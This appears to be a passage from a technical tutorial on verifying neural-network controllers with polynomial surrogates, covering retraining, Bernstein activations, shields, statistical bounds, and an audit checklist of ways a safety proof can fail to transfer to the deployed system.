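where γ is a positive constant no larger than 1/δ, and η is an upper limit on how fast dB/dt can fall while the input is constant. Integrating twice shows that B stays non-negative until the next reading.

In the example with error 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a rough calculation gives η ≤ 5.3, so the margin is at most 0.27. In the earlier proof with B = 1 − x² and γ = 1, dB/dt + B is at least 0.9975, which exceeds this margin. The set |x| ≤ 1 therefore remains safe when the controller acts ten times per unit of time. This is a proof only if η is a guaranteed upper bound. Chaubey and colleagues estimated η by numerical search in their simulations, and every simulated trajectory stayed safe.

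## Changing the controller so that it is easier to approximate

If the error bound stays too large for a proof, the designer can change the controller instead of the analysis. The designer can retrain the network so that its output changes more slowly as its input changes, or build it from polynomial activation functions, which need no approximation. Another option is to run the polynomial in place of the network or as a fallback that overrides it. The proof covers the controller that the verifier analysed, which may not be the original network.

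### Retraining for a smaller Lipschitz constant

On the pendulum balanced on a cart, ReachNN's analysis became useless by the tenth control step because the controller had a computed Lipschitz constant of 874.5. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a second network κ′ to imitate the first, by minimising

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(κ′(xᵢ), κ(xᵢ)) + λ·‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_S‖.

The sum measures how much the two networks' outputs differ at N sample states. The product of spectral norms is the simple Lipschitz bound described earlier, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. The gradient of a spectral norm acts only on the direction that the matrix stretches most, so training can reduce the bound without shrinking all the weights.

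The second network has a computed constant of 14.7, about 60 times smaller than the first network's. Reducing the sampling term to 0.01 on the initial box would take about 470 million samples instead of 6 × 10¹⁵. ReachNN also computed much tighter reachable sets for this network.

Part of the 60-fold drop from 874.5 to 14.7 may come from a tighter bound rather than a controller that reacts more gently. Both numbers are upper bounds, and the architecture also changed, from five layers with 100, 1, 2, 1 and 2 neurons to three layers of 50. The drop helps ReachNN either way, because ReachNN uses the computed constant.

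Sometimes the computed constant can be reduced without changing the controller at all. The earlier example network, 0.1·max(2x₁, 0) + 2·max(0.1x₂, 0), has a computed constant of about 4.0. Since max(cz, 0) = c·max(z, 0) for any positive c, the same function can be written as

0.447·max(0.447x₁, 0) + 0.447·max(0.447x₂, 0),

where 0.447 stands for √0.2. The product of the norms is now 0.28, which is the true constant. A proof for the rescaled network also covers the original, apart from rounding.

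Retraining changes the function, and a strong penalty can make the controller too weak. For example, on the plant dx/dt = x + u, a controller that returns zero at x = 0 and has a Lipschitz constant below 1 can't stabilise the equilibrium, because its correction is always smaller in magnitude than x.

The proof covers only the retrained network, so the engineer has to deploy that one. To extend the proof to the original, the verifier would have to find a number η such that |κ′(x) − κ(x)| ≤ η on the whole domain and add it to the error bound. Agreement at the training samples doesn't provide η, and bounding the difference between samples would again require the constant of 874.5. An integer program like Sherlock's could compute η for two ReLU networks, but Huang and colleagues compared theirs only through plots of simulated trajectories. Their experiment covers just one plant and one pair of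 networks.

### Networks with polynomial activations

Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *DeepBern-Nets*, replace the activation function of each neuron with a polynomial whose shape the network learns. On an interval [l, u] that contains the neuron's weighted sum z, the activation is

σ(z) = Σₖ cₖ · C(n, k) · sᵏ · (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with s = (z − l)/(u − l).

This is ReachNN's Bernstein formula in one variable, except that the coefficients c₀, …, cₙ are trained instead of sampled from another function. The polynomial doesn't approximate another activation function, so there is no approximation error to bound.

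As with ReachNN's polynomials, the activation's output always lies between the smallest and largest coefficients. Finding these bounds only requires comparing the n + 1 coefficients, without samples or a Lipschitz constant.

The range given by the coefficients can still be too wide. With coefficients 0, 1 and 0 on [0, 1], the activation is 2z(1 − z), which never exceeds 0.5, but the coefficients allow values up to 1. Splitting the interval at 0.5 gives the same polynomial coefficients of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the left half and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the right. The bound is now exactly [0, 0.5]. The new coefficients take little computation because they are repeated averages of neighbouring old ones, and the same calculation restricts an activation to any smaller interval.

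Khedr and Shoukry's verifier, Bern-IBP, uses these ranges for the activations and interval arithmetic for the weighted sums. The interval arithmetic causes the remaining overapproximation, because it discards the relations between neurons.

A network with polynomial activations is itself a polynomial, so multiplying it out would avoid this loss, but the result is usually far too large to use. A controller with 17 inputs and one hidden layer of degree-9 activations can have about 3.1 million coefficients for each output. If the plant is linear, the state after 20 control steps is a polynomial of degree 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, in the initial state.

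Training also has to update the interval [l, u] of every neuron, which adds 0.2 to 5 times the usual training time. High-degree polynomials often make training unstable because their slopes grow quickly. For a Bernstein activation, the slope is at most 2n·max|cₖ|/(u − l). Khedr and Shoukry state this bound without dividing by the width of the interval, which is correct only for widths of at least 1. For example, σ(z) = z on [0, 0.1] has slope 1, but the formula without the width gives a bound of 0.2.

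The experiments used image classifiers with up to millions of parameters, trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. For a large share of the test images, Bern-IBP proved that no change up to a given size alters the predicted class. Interval arithmetic that ignored the Bernstein structure couldn't prove this for any of the networks. This is good evidence for the coefficient bounds, but both methods ran on the same polynomial networks, so the experiments don't compare Bern-IBP with verifiers for ReLU networks.

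If a designer trains the controller with these activations from the start, the proof applies to the controller itself. An existing tanh or ReLU controller would need a polynomial approximation, which is all the proof would cover.

### Backward reachability with BernBRS

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses the same type of network to work backwards from a target set. It computes an inner set of inputs that all provably lead to the target, and an outer set that provably contains every input that does. Inputs between the two remain undecided. If the target is the unsafe set, the inner set contains inputs proven to lead to failure, which the forward methods in earlier sections can't provide.

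BernBRS preserves some of the relations that Bern-IBP loses by enclosing each activation between two parallel lines. The slope s is that of the chord through the activation's endpoints. Subtracting the line sz from the activation leaves a polynomial with the coefficients

eᵢ = cᵢ − s·zᵢ,

where the points zᵢ divide the interval evenly. The smallest and largest eᵢ are the offsets of the two lines. Each activation thus gets a linear surrogate with an error interval, even though it was already a polynomial. The error is the price of avoiding the enormous exact polynomial, and halving the neuron's interval reduces it to about a quarter.

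BernBRS then combines these lines across the layers as α,β-CROWN does. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the input box or the intervals of selected neurons. Splitting neurons helps when there are many inputs, because a neuron's weighted sum is then rarely near the ends of its interval. For a neuron with 1,024 inputs and random weights, nearly all values lie in the middle 9% of the interval.

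The table shows the average share of the true input set that the inner set covered for image classifiers with four hidden layers. Albool and Shoukry trained one version of each classifier with limits on the slopes of its activations and on how unevenly its weight matrices stretch distances. They trained the other version with interval bounds in the loss.

| Images | Neurons per layer | Limited slopes | Interval bounds in the loss |
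|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100 | 63% | 70% |
| MNIST digits | 500 | 48% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 100 | 65% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 500 | 48% | 2% |

Limiting the slopes helped most on the large networks. But the interval-based training for those networks used much smaller input boxes than the test, so the comparison doesn't show that interval-based training is generally worse. Each run took at most 176 seconds. A method that used similar linear bounds but split only the input box found no inner set in any of the 108 runs.

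Albool and Shoukry also analysed a controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated legged robot with 17 state variables and six control inputs. The controller has one hidden layer of 128 neurons with degree-9 activations. They replaced each step of the simulator with a linear approximation and merged the plant and controller into one network with two layers per control step. The extra neurons that carry the state forward add no error, because an activation with evenly spaced coefficients is exactly a straight line.

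The analysis covered five falls and went as far back as 20 control steps, or one second, before each one. It used 200 combinations of fall, number of steps and initial box, and took 12.4 hours of GPU time. On this problem, 99.6% of the splits divided the input box, so splitting neurons seems to matter less for controllers with few inputs than for image classifiers.

The proofs cover the trained controller and the linear plant model, but not the simulator or a real robot. For one of the five falls, the path used for the linear model differed from the recorded states by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the smaller initial box, so a proof about that model is weak evidence of what the simulator would do.

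### Deploying the polynomial

If the polynomial replaces the network as the controller, the proof no longer has to account for approximation error. In the earlier example with the plant dx/dt = x + u, the network could differ from −2x by up to 0.05, so the proof showed convergence only to the band |x| ≤ 0.05. With −2x as the controller, the closed loop is dx/dt = −x, and x converges to zero.

A completed flowpipe proof may already cover the polynomial controller. If the error interval at every control step contains zero, the computed sets include the system's behaviour under the polynomials alone. But the proof covers each polynomial only at its own control step, so the controller would have to switch polynomials on the same schedule, and the system would have to start in the same initial set.

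Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, instead search for a simple program that works from every permitted initial state for unlimited time. In their experiments, the program consists of linear controllers and rules for choosing between them. The search works as follows:

1. Pick an initial state that no proven region covers yet, and a box of initial states around it.
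2. Adjust the coefficients of a linear controller by random search, so that it imitates the network along simulated trajectories. Unsafe states receive a large penalty.
3. Look for a barrier certificate for this controller with a sum-of-squares program. If there is none, halve the box and return to step 2.
4. Store the controller with its proven region, and return to step 1 until the regions cover all initial states.

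For a Duffing oscillator, this produced two controllers, 0.39x − 1.41y and 0.88x − 2.34y, where x is the position and y the velocity. The proof for each controller held for only some of the initial states, but the two proofs together covered all of them. The search may never finish, because the boxes can keep shrinking.

The network is useful even if the engineer intends to deploy only the program. Zhu and colleagues could not train a safe linear controller directly by reinforcement learning for a pendulum with a tight limit on the control input, but they quickly found one when they used a trained network as a guide.

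### Using the program as a fallback

The program can also act as a shield for the network. At every control step, the shield predicts the next state under the network's output. If that state lies in the proven region, the shield sends the network's output to the plant. Otherwise it sends the program's output, which keeps the state inside the region.

For example, the program u = −0.7x keeps the state of the discrete-time plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u within |x| ≤ 1. At x = 0.6, a network output of 0.2 would give a next state of 0.92, so the shield allows it. An output of 0.5 would give 1.22, so the shield uses the program's output of −0.42 instead, and the next state is 0.3.

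The safety proof covers the network, program and shield together. It needs no error bound for the network, because the shield checks every output before it reaches the plant. If the program imitates the network poorly, the shield intervenes more often, but the system remains safe. The shield can also override harmless actions, since some states outside the proven region may be safe.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, simulating each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. In seven of the systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows five of the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settled.

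| System | Runs in which the network failed | Shield interventions | Extra run time | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

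The shield prevented every failure. Using the program alone made all 15 systems settle more slowly, by 3% for a motor and by a factor of 3.5 for the self-driving car. The shield recovers most of this lost performance when the network is usually safe. Even on the oscillator, it intervened in only 1.9% of decisions, and 74% of those interventions prevented an unsafe action.

A more detailed description of the safe region isn't always worthwhile. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising the barrier's degree from 4 to 8 reduced the number of interventions by 4% but increased the extra run time from 7% to 27%.

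A shield is also easier to update than a network. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole on the cart by 0.15 metres, the existing network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs. Finding a new program and proof took 239 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network of that size. The new shield prevented the failures with eight interventions.

Both the proof and the shield's predictions depend on the plant model. Zhu and colleagues approximate the plant's motion during each 0.01-second step with a straight line. They can include a bounded disturbance in the model, but the proof applies only to the simplified plant unless that bound also covers the approximation error.

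### Training with the verifier's bounds

A designer can also include the verifier's calculations in the original training, so that no second controller is needed. The HalfCheetah controller is a 2026 example. Albool and Shoukry trained it by reinforcement learning with the loss

L = L_RL + λ·(average squared width of the output intervals).

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss. For each observed state, the program places a small box around it and computes an interval for each of the six control inputs. Wide intervals increase the loss, so training favours networks with tight bounds. Unlike the product of norms in Huang and colleagues' retraining, this penalty depends on the states the robot visits. The box size and λ start at zero and rise gradually, so the network can learn to move the robot before the penalty takes full effect.

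Other methods use the result of a closed-loop analysis during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN Controlled Systems* (2025), for example, uses the result of a barrier certificate search. Shen and Chou's DiffReach (2026) makes the calculation of reachable sets differentiable, so training could in principle adjust a network's weights to shrink those sets directly.

The verifier still has to analyse the final network, because a low training loss is not a proof. Tight bounds also don't make a controller safe. The HalfCheetah penalty favours narrow output intervals but does not penalise falling, and the trained robot fell in 8 of 50 test runs.

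## Where the guarantee on the original network is lost

Even a correct proof applies to the network running on the machine only if the error interval I contains κ(x) − p(x) on the whole domain D, every state the controller reads lies in D, the hardware computes the same κ that was analysed, and the plant model covers the real plant's behaviour. An auditor can check these conditions separately, mostly from the verifier's logs.

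### Errors measured only on samples

The easiest mistake is to use the largest error found at sample points as the error bound. Consider this network with three ReLU neurons:

κ(x) = 200·max(x − a, 0) − 400·max(x − a − 0.005, 0) + 200·max(x − a − 0.01, 0).

For example, a network's output on [0, 1] might be zero except for a bump of height 1 between a and a + 0.01. A random sample hits the bump with probability 0.01, so 100 samples all miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. When they all miss, regression returns the polynomial p = 0 and the measured error is zero, although the true error is 1.

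Evenly spaced samples can miss the bump too. If the samples are at 0.005, 0.015 and so on, a bump from 0.505 to 0.515 is zero at both of the nearest samples. The missed bump can be accounted for with the Lipschitz constant, which is 200. Every state is within 0.005 of a sample, so the sound bound is 0 + 200 × 0.005 = 1, the height of the bump.

More samples help much less when there are several state variables. With 13 ReLU neurons, a network can produce a similar bump in four variables that fills less than a billionth of the unit box. A hundred million random samples would all miss it with a probability of about 96%. Training is unlikely to produce such a bump by accident, but a proof is supposed to rule it out.

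An error bound that equals the largest measured error is a sign that the guarantee on the original network has been lost. Searching for the maximum error by gradient ascent has the same weakness, because it gives only a lower bound on that maximum. Restoring the guarantee requires a bound that holds at every state, such as one from Sherlock's integer program, POLAR's neuron-by-neuron remainders, or ReachNN's samples plus a Lipschitz term (with the corrected constant for p when there are several variables).

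### What a statistical bound covers

Samples can support a weaker claim. Suppose the verifier fixes the polynomial p and an error bound ε, then draws N new states independently from some distribution and finds no error above ε. If the bound failed on more than 1% of the distribution, the chance of this result would be below 0.99ᴺ, which is less than one in a million for N = 1,375. The verifier can then claim, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that the bound holds on at least 99% of the sampled distribution.

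Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, give the general formula. To show that at most a share α of the distribution violates the bound, with confidence 1 − δ, the verifier needs

ln δ / ln(1 − α)

samples, rounded up. For α = δ = 0.05 this is only 59. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula.

The samples must not be the ones used to fit p, since a polynomial with 1,375 coefficients can usually match 1,375 samples exactly. Scenario optimisation, which *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) used to fit a simpler model of a neural network, allows the same samples to be used for fitting and checking, but needs more of them. If the fit minimises the largest sampled error, a standard result is that (2/α)(ln(1/δ) + d) samples are enough, where d is the number of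 unknowns. A quadratic in four variables has 15 coefficients, and ε is one more unknown, so d = 16 and the same claim about 99% of the distribution takes about 6,000 samples.

Conformal prediction instead chooses ε from the measured errors. The usual version, called marginal, guarantees its coverage only on average over possible sets of calibration samples. For 100 samples and a target of 95%, it uses the fifth-largest error. Huang, Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for any one set of samples, the true coverage has a 43.6% chance of falling below 95%. The training-conditional version uses the second-largest error, which reduces this chance to 3.7%. In their experiment, the training-conditional version made the final reachable set 27% larger by volume with 100 samples and 3% larger with 5,000. A verifier usually computes the bound only once, so an auditor should ask for the training-conditional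 version.

### A loop can steer into the remaining 1%

A bound that holds on 99% of states doesn't imply that 99% of runs are safe, because the loop determines which states occur. Take the bump network with a = 0.5, the surrogate p = 0 and the discrete-time plant

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.2525 + u.

The surrogate is exact on 99% of [0, 1]. From x = 0, the surrogate loop approaches 0.505 from below, so it stays under a limit of 0.6. The real loop follows the same path for seven steps and reaches 0.501, which lies inside the bump. The network then returns 0.21 instead of 0, and the next state is 0.714, which is over the limit.

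If the states start evenly spread over [0, 1], within seven steps the surrogate loop concentrates them in an interval of width 1/128, where their density is 128 times the sampled density. In general, if the density at some step is at most c times the sampled density, the surrogate's bound fails at that step with probability at most c × 1%. For c = 128 this limit is above 100%, so it is useless. Other loops can have the same problem, because most controllers are designed to bring many states into a small region.

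Huang, Zhang and colleagues show a similar effect on a linear plant with five state variables. They calibrated reachable sets on runs with random initial states and random inputs, aiming for 95% coverage. When they then started the runs at corners of the initial set and applied a constant extreme input, coverage fell to 66.7% and 11.3% for two methods that calibrate the sets directly on the states.

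Their own method kept the coverage close to 100%, with final sets about six times as large. It calibrates the difference between each run and a fitted model's prediction. This difference is mostly noise, which has the same distribution whatever the controller does. The method doesn't solve the problem for a surrogate, because κ(x) − p(x) is a fixed function of the state, so its values depend entirely on which states the loop visits. Huang, Zhang and colleagues can guarantee coverage for every controller by enlarging the sets, but this again requires a worst-case bound, here on the model error over all permitted states and inputs.

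Other recent methods also tie their guarantees to a distribution or a volume. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines conformal error bounds for a learned plant model with neural network verification, for initial states drawn from a fixed distribution. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses scenario optimisation to limit the volume of states in which a learned certificate breaks its conditions. The required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of state variables, but a small chance of violation remains. With a barrier certificate, a trajectory could cross the barrier where the condition fails.

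Sampling whole runs avoids the steering problem. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, draw initial states and disturbances at random and simulate the network in closed loop for a fixed number of steps. If no run violates a constraint, they can bound the probability that another run drawn in the same way will violate one. By the formula above, 1,375 safe runs support the claim that at least 99% of runs are safe. Lowering the bound on the failure probability to one in a million takes 13.8 million safe runs.

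This method doesn't need a surrogate. For a pole on a cart and a quadrotor, it verified regions 6 and 224 times as large, respectively, as regions with a mathematical certificate. But the certificate gives a worst-case guarantee, whereas this method's guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the sampled distribution, the chosen number of steps and the simulator.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that the geometric error can also be large even when the missed probability is small. A thin part of the reachable set may contain few samples and still extend far into the unsafe region. They prove that locating the whole set to within a distance r can require a number of random runs that grows like (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables, L is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop and T is the length of the run.

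The formula gives a lower bound on the number of runs needed for the hardest systems. For example, with LT = 1, an accuracy of one tenth of the initial set's radius, and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the bound is 39,000 runs for four state variables and 1.3 billion for eight.

Judging by the fitted slopes, halving the error in the robot arm simulations took about 12 times as many runs with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. Choosing the initial states adversarially reduced these factors to about 7 and 23. So a few thousand samples are enough only because a claim about 99% of the distribution is much weaker than a claim about the whole set.

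### Trajectories that leave the domain

Huang and colleagues' ReachNN theorem requires the inclusion condition to hold at every control step. The condition can fail if the user took D from simulations, reused one polynomial for the whole run, or computed D before a later operation enlarged the set.

The error bound can fail just outside D. For the chord that replaced −tanh(x) on [0.4, 0.6], the error interval was [−0.0036, 0], but the error is +0.0016 at x = 0.62 and +0.0112 at x = 0.7. The tool will not report this in its log unless it tests whether each computed set lies inside its domain.

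If the sets leave D at some reading, the proof still holds up to that reading. The verifier can enlarge D, bound the error again and continue from there. States between readings may lie outside D, because the controller doesn't read them. This exception doesn't apply to barrier conditions for continuous feedback.

### A proof about another controller

The analysed function may also differ from the deployed one. The engineer may have verified a retrained network but deployed the original, or changed the input scaling after the proof. Actuator limits are easy to overlook. With the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the controller −tanh(x), every state with |x| below about 5 returns to zero. If the actuator can't deliver more than 0.3 in either direction, this holds only for |x| below 1.5.

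One quick test is to run the deployed code on many states in D and check that each output lies in p(x) + I. If any output falls outside that interval, the proof doesn't apply to this code. Passing the test isn't enough to transfer the proof, which, as with a retrained network, requires a proven bound on the difference between the two controllers.

The same problem arises when the simplified controller is a network. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) replaces a controller that solves an optimisation problem with a trained network. To draw conclusions about the original system, the method also bounds the distance between the trajectories of the two systems.

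### Proofs, violations and UNKNOWN

If these conditions hold, a safety proof that covers the surrogate plus its error also applies to the network. Convergence proofs also apply, but with a constant error bound they usually show convergence only to a region around the equilibrium.

A violation in the surrogate loop does not imply one in the original loop. In the tanh example, the next state of the surrogate loop is 0.4145x − 0.0657 + e. Suppose that states below 0.098 are unsafe. With x = 0.4 and e = −0.0036, the surrogate loop reaches 0.096, which is unsafe. But the chord matches the network exactly at x = 0.4, so the actual approximation error there is zero and the original loop's next state is 0.100. No other state in [0.4, 0.6] leads to a lower value, so the violation doesn't exist in the original loop.

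To test a reported violation, the verifier simulates the system with the original network from the same initial state. If the trajectory enters the unsafe set by more than the simulation error, the system is unsafe. If it stays safe, only that initial state has passed, and a neighbouring one could still fail. The verifier can then search nearby for a real violation, or reduce the error bound and run the analysis again. Simulating the surrogate with e = 0 isn't enough to confirm or rule out a violation, because the system follows a different path under the original network.

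Some methods produce real counterexamples directly. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compute the worst outcome from every state under disturbances and sensor errors. When they can solve this optimisation exactly, as they can for simple controllers, a violation comes with the disturbances and sensor errors that cause it. For a neural network, they instead bound the range of its output, so a safety proof is still sound but a violation may not be real.

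An UNKNOWN result may be due to a poor surrogate, so it is not evidence about safety. In *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a degree-3 Bernstein polynomial for an oscillator's controller had such a large error bound that the semidefinite program returned an empty set. The paper's remedies are to raise the degree or to use separate low-degree polynomials on smaller boxes.

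### Rounding and solver tolerances

Even copying a surrogate into a report can invalidate its error bound if the numbers are rounded. Sherlock's bound for Tora was 0.0178211, so writing 0.0178 makes it slightly too small. Rounding the polynomial can have a larger effect. With the constant and the four linear coefficients rounded to two decimals, p can change by up to 0.017 on the initial box, which is almost as much as the error bound. The verifier should therefore store the exact coefficients it analysed and round interval endpoints outwards.

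Integer programming solvers also use rounded numbers. Sherlock's upper bound is valid only if the solver is right that no state reaches a higher value, and a solver that wrongly discards part of the search can miss such a state. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness, and cite earlier work that exploited numerical faults in an integer programming solver.

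A simpler mistake is to read the wrong number from the solver's output. Many solvers stop when the best solution found is close enough to the proven limit. If the largest error a solver has found is 0.0500 and the proven limit is 0.0505, the sound bound is 0.0505.

Tolerances can also cause false violations. If the solver accepts t = 10⁻⁵ as zero in the ReLU constraint r ≤ v + Mt, and M = 1,000, the neuron's output r can exceed its correct value by 0.01. A smaller M reduces this error. For the decisive bound, it's worth adding a margin larger than the tolerance and repeating the calculation with another solver or in exact arithmetic.

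In a sum-of-squares proof, the solver returns a matrix Q for which vᵀQv matches the required polynomial only approximately. Even a tiny mismatch can invalidate the proof. For example, x⁴ − 10⁻⁹ is negative for |x| < 0.0056, but a solver that ignores coefficients below 10⁻⁸ would treat it as x⁴, which is a perfect square, and wrongly accept it as nonnegative.

The verifier can often repair the result without solving the problem again. It spreads the mismatch over the entries of Q to get a corrected matrix that matches the polynomial exactly. If Q has s rows and no entry changes by more than m, the corrected matrix has no negative eigenvalues as long as the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least s·m. With m = 10⁻⁷, this threshold is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 21-row matrix of Tora's surrogate and 0.0047 for the 46,665-row matrix that describes every neuron. The verifier must also compute the smallest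 eigenvalue with a guaranteed error bound.

### The network in low precision

A proof normally concerns the network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network computes with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. Szász and colleagues give the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in double precision equals 0 if evaluated from left to right, rounding down, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next, so the same state can produce different outputs.

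They built networks that use such differences to detect where they are running and then change their behaviour. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of these networks correctly. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't help, because it still analyses a different function from the one the hardware computes.

Single-precision rounding usually makes little difference to networks that weren't built to exploit it. Low-precision weights can have a much larger effect. If a neuron has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, rounding its weights to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1 can change the weighted sum by up to 0.39.

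In a closed-loop proof, the verifier can add this error to I. To do so, it needs a bound proven for every possible order of operations, not a typical value from tests. Such a bound would also expose a network with a switch hidden in its rounding errors, because the bound would be large. Alternatively, the verifier can analyse the rounded network directly. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an option, because its rounding errors have known limits. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with the same problem for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

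### The plant model and the clock

Xie and Alanwar state that their proofs cover only the discretised plant. They discretise it with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, whose error in one step of length h is proportional to h⁵. They don't add this error to the reachable sets, and they expect it to be far smaller than their approximation errors.

This is plausible for short steps, but it depends on the method and the step length. For dx/dt = −x, one Runge–Kutta step of length 0.1 multiplies the state by a factor that is wrong by about 8 × 10⁻⁸. A straight-line step of the same length is wrong by 0.005, and a Runge–Kutta step of length 1 is wrong by 0.007.

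A verifier that checks the state only when the controller reads it can miss a violation between readings, even if the checked states are exact. For example, the plant dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ rotates its state. If it starts at (0, 1) and the controller reads it every π units of time, x₁ is zero at every reading but reaches 1 or −1 in between. Flowpipes that cover the whole interval between readings include these values. If the verifier has only the states at the readings but can prove that x₁ changes at a rate of at most v, it can rule out violations of a bound on x₁ by requiring a margin of v times half the interval at each reading.

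Delay is another common omission. Without it, the plant dx/dt = x + u with κ(x) = −2x and a held input is stable for control steps δ below ln 3, or about 1.1. If each output arrives one control step late, the next state is

xⱼ₊₁ = e^δ·xⱼ − 2(e^δ − 1)·xⱼ₋₁,

and the loop is stable only for δ below ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The verifier can include a delay of one step by storing the previous input as an additional state variable. For a shorter delay, it can split the control step at the moment when the new input arrives, and use an interval if that moment varies.

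Sensor noise changes the state that the network reads. Lin and colleagues treat the measured state as the true state plus a bounded error, which can represent any estimator if the bound is large enough. The verifier can substitute x + s for x in a polynomial surrogate, where s is the sensor error, but D must then contain all the measured states. The Lipschitz constants computed for ReachNN's two cart controllers imply that a sensor error of 0.001 could change the original network's output by up to 0.87 and the retrained network's by up to 0.015.

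Errors in the plant model enter the analysis as a disturbance w. The proof is only as reliable as the bound on w, which usually comes from data or engineering judgement. Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out that the bound must cover every value of the noise that occurs, so no finite bound is enough for unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise.

All these errors use up the same safety margin. Suppose the network stays within 0.05 of −2x in the continuous-time example and reads the state with an error s of at most 0.1. The loop is then

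dx/dt = −x − 2s + e + w.

At x = 1, the first term pushes the state inwards at speed 1. Sensor error can reduce this by 0.2 and the surrogate's error by 0.05, which leaves 0.75 for errors in the plant model. The surrogate must now be valid for measured states up to 1.1 in magnitude.

### Audit checklist

| What to check | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error bound | It equals the largest sampled error | Bound the error over all of D |
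| Statistical claim | Reused samples, or a new controller or initial distribution | Draw new samples of complete runs and state the distribution |
| Domain | A computed set extends outside D at a reading | Enlarge D and bound the error again |
| Deployed controller | An output lies outside p(x) + I | Add a bound on the difference, or verify the deployed version |
| Reported violation | The network's own trajectory is safe | Search nearby or tighten the error bound |
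| UNKNOWN | Someone treats it as safe or unsafe | Refine the analysis |
| Integer program | The bound is the best solution found | Use the proven limit and add a margin |
| Sum-of-squares proof | The coefficients match only approximately | Correct Q and check its smallest eigenvalue |
| Network arithmetic | The proof assumes real numbers | Add a proven rounding bound to I |
| Plant over time | The proof covers only a discrete formula | Add the step error and enclose the states between readings |
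| Delay and sensors | The network reads exact states and responds instantly | Add the previous input and the sensor error as variables |
| Plant model | There is no disturbance term | Add one and justify its bound |
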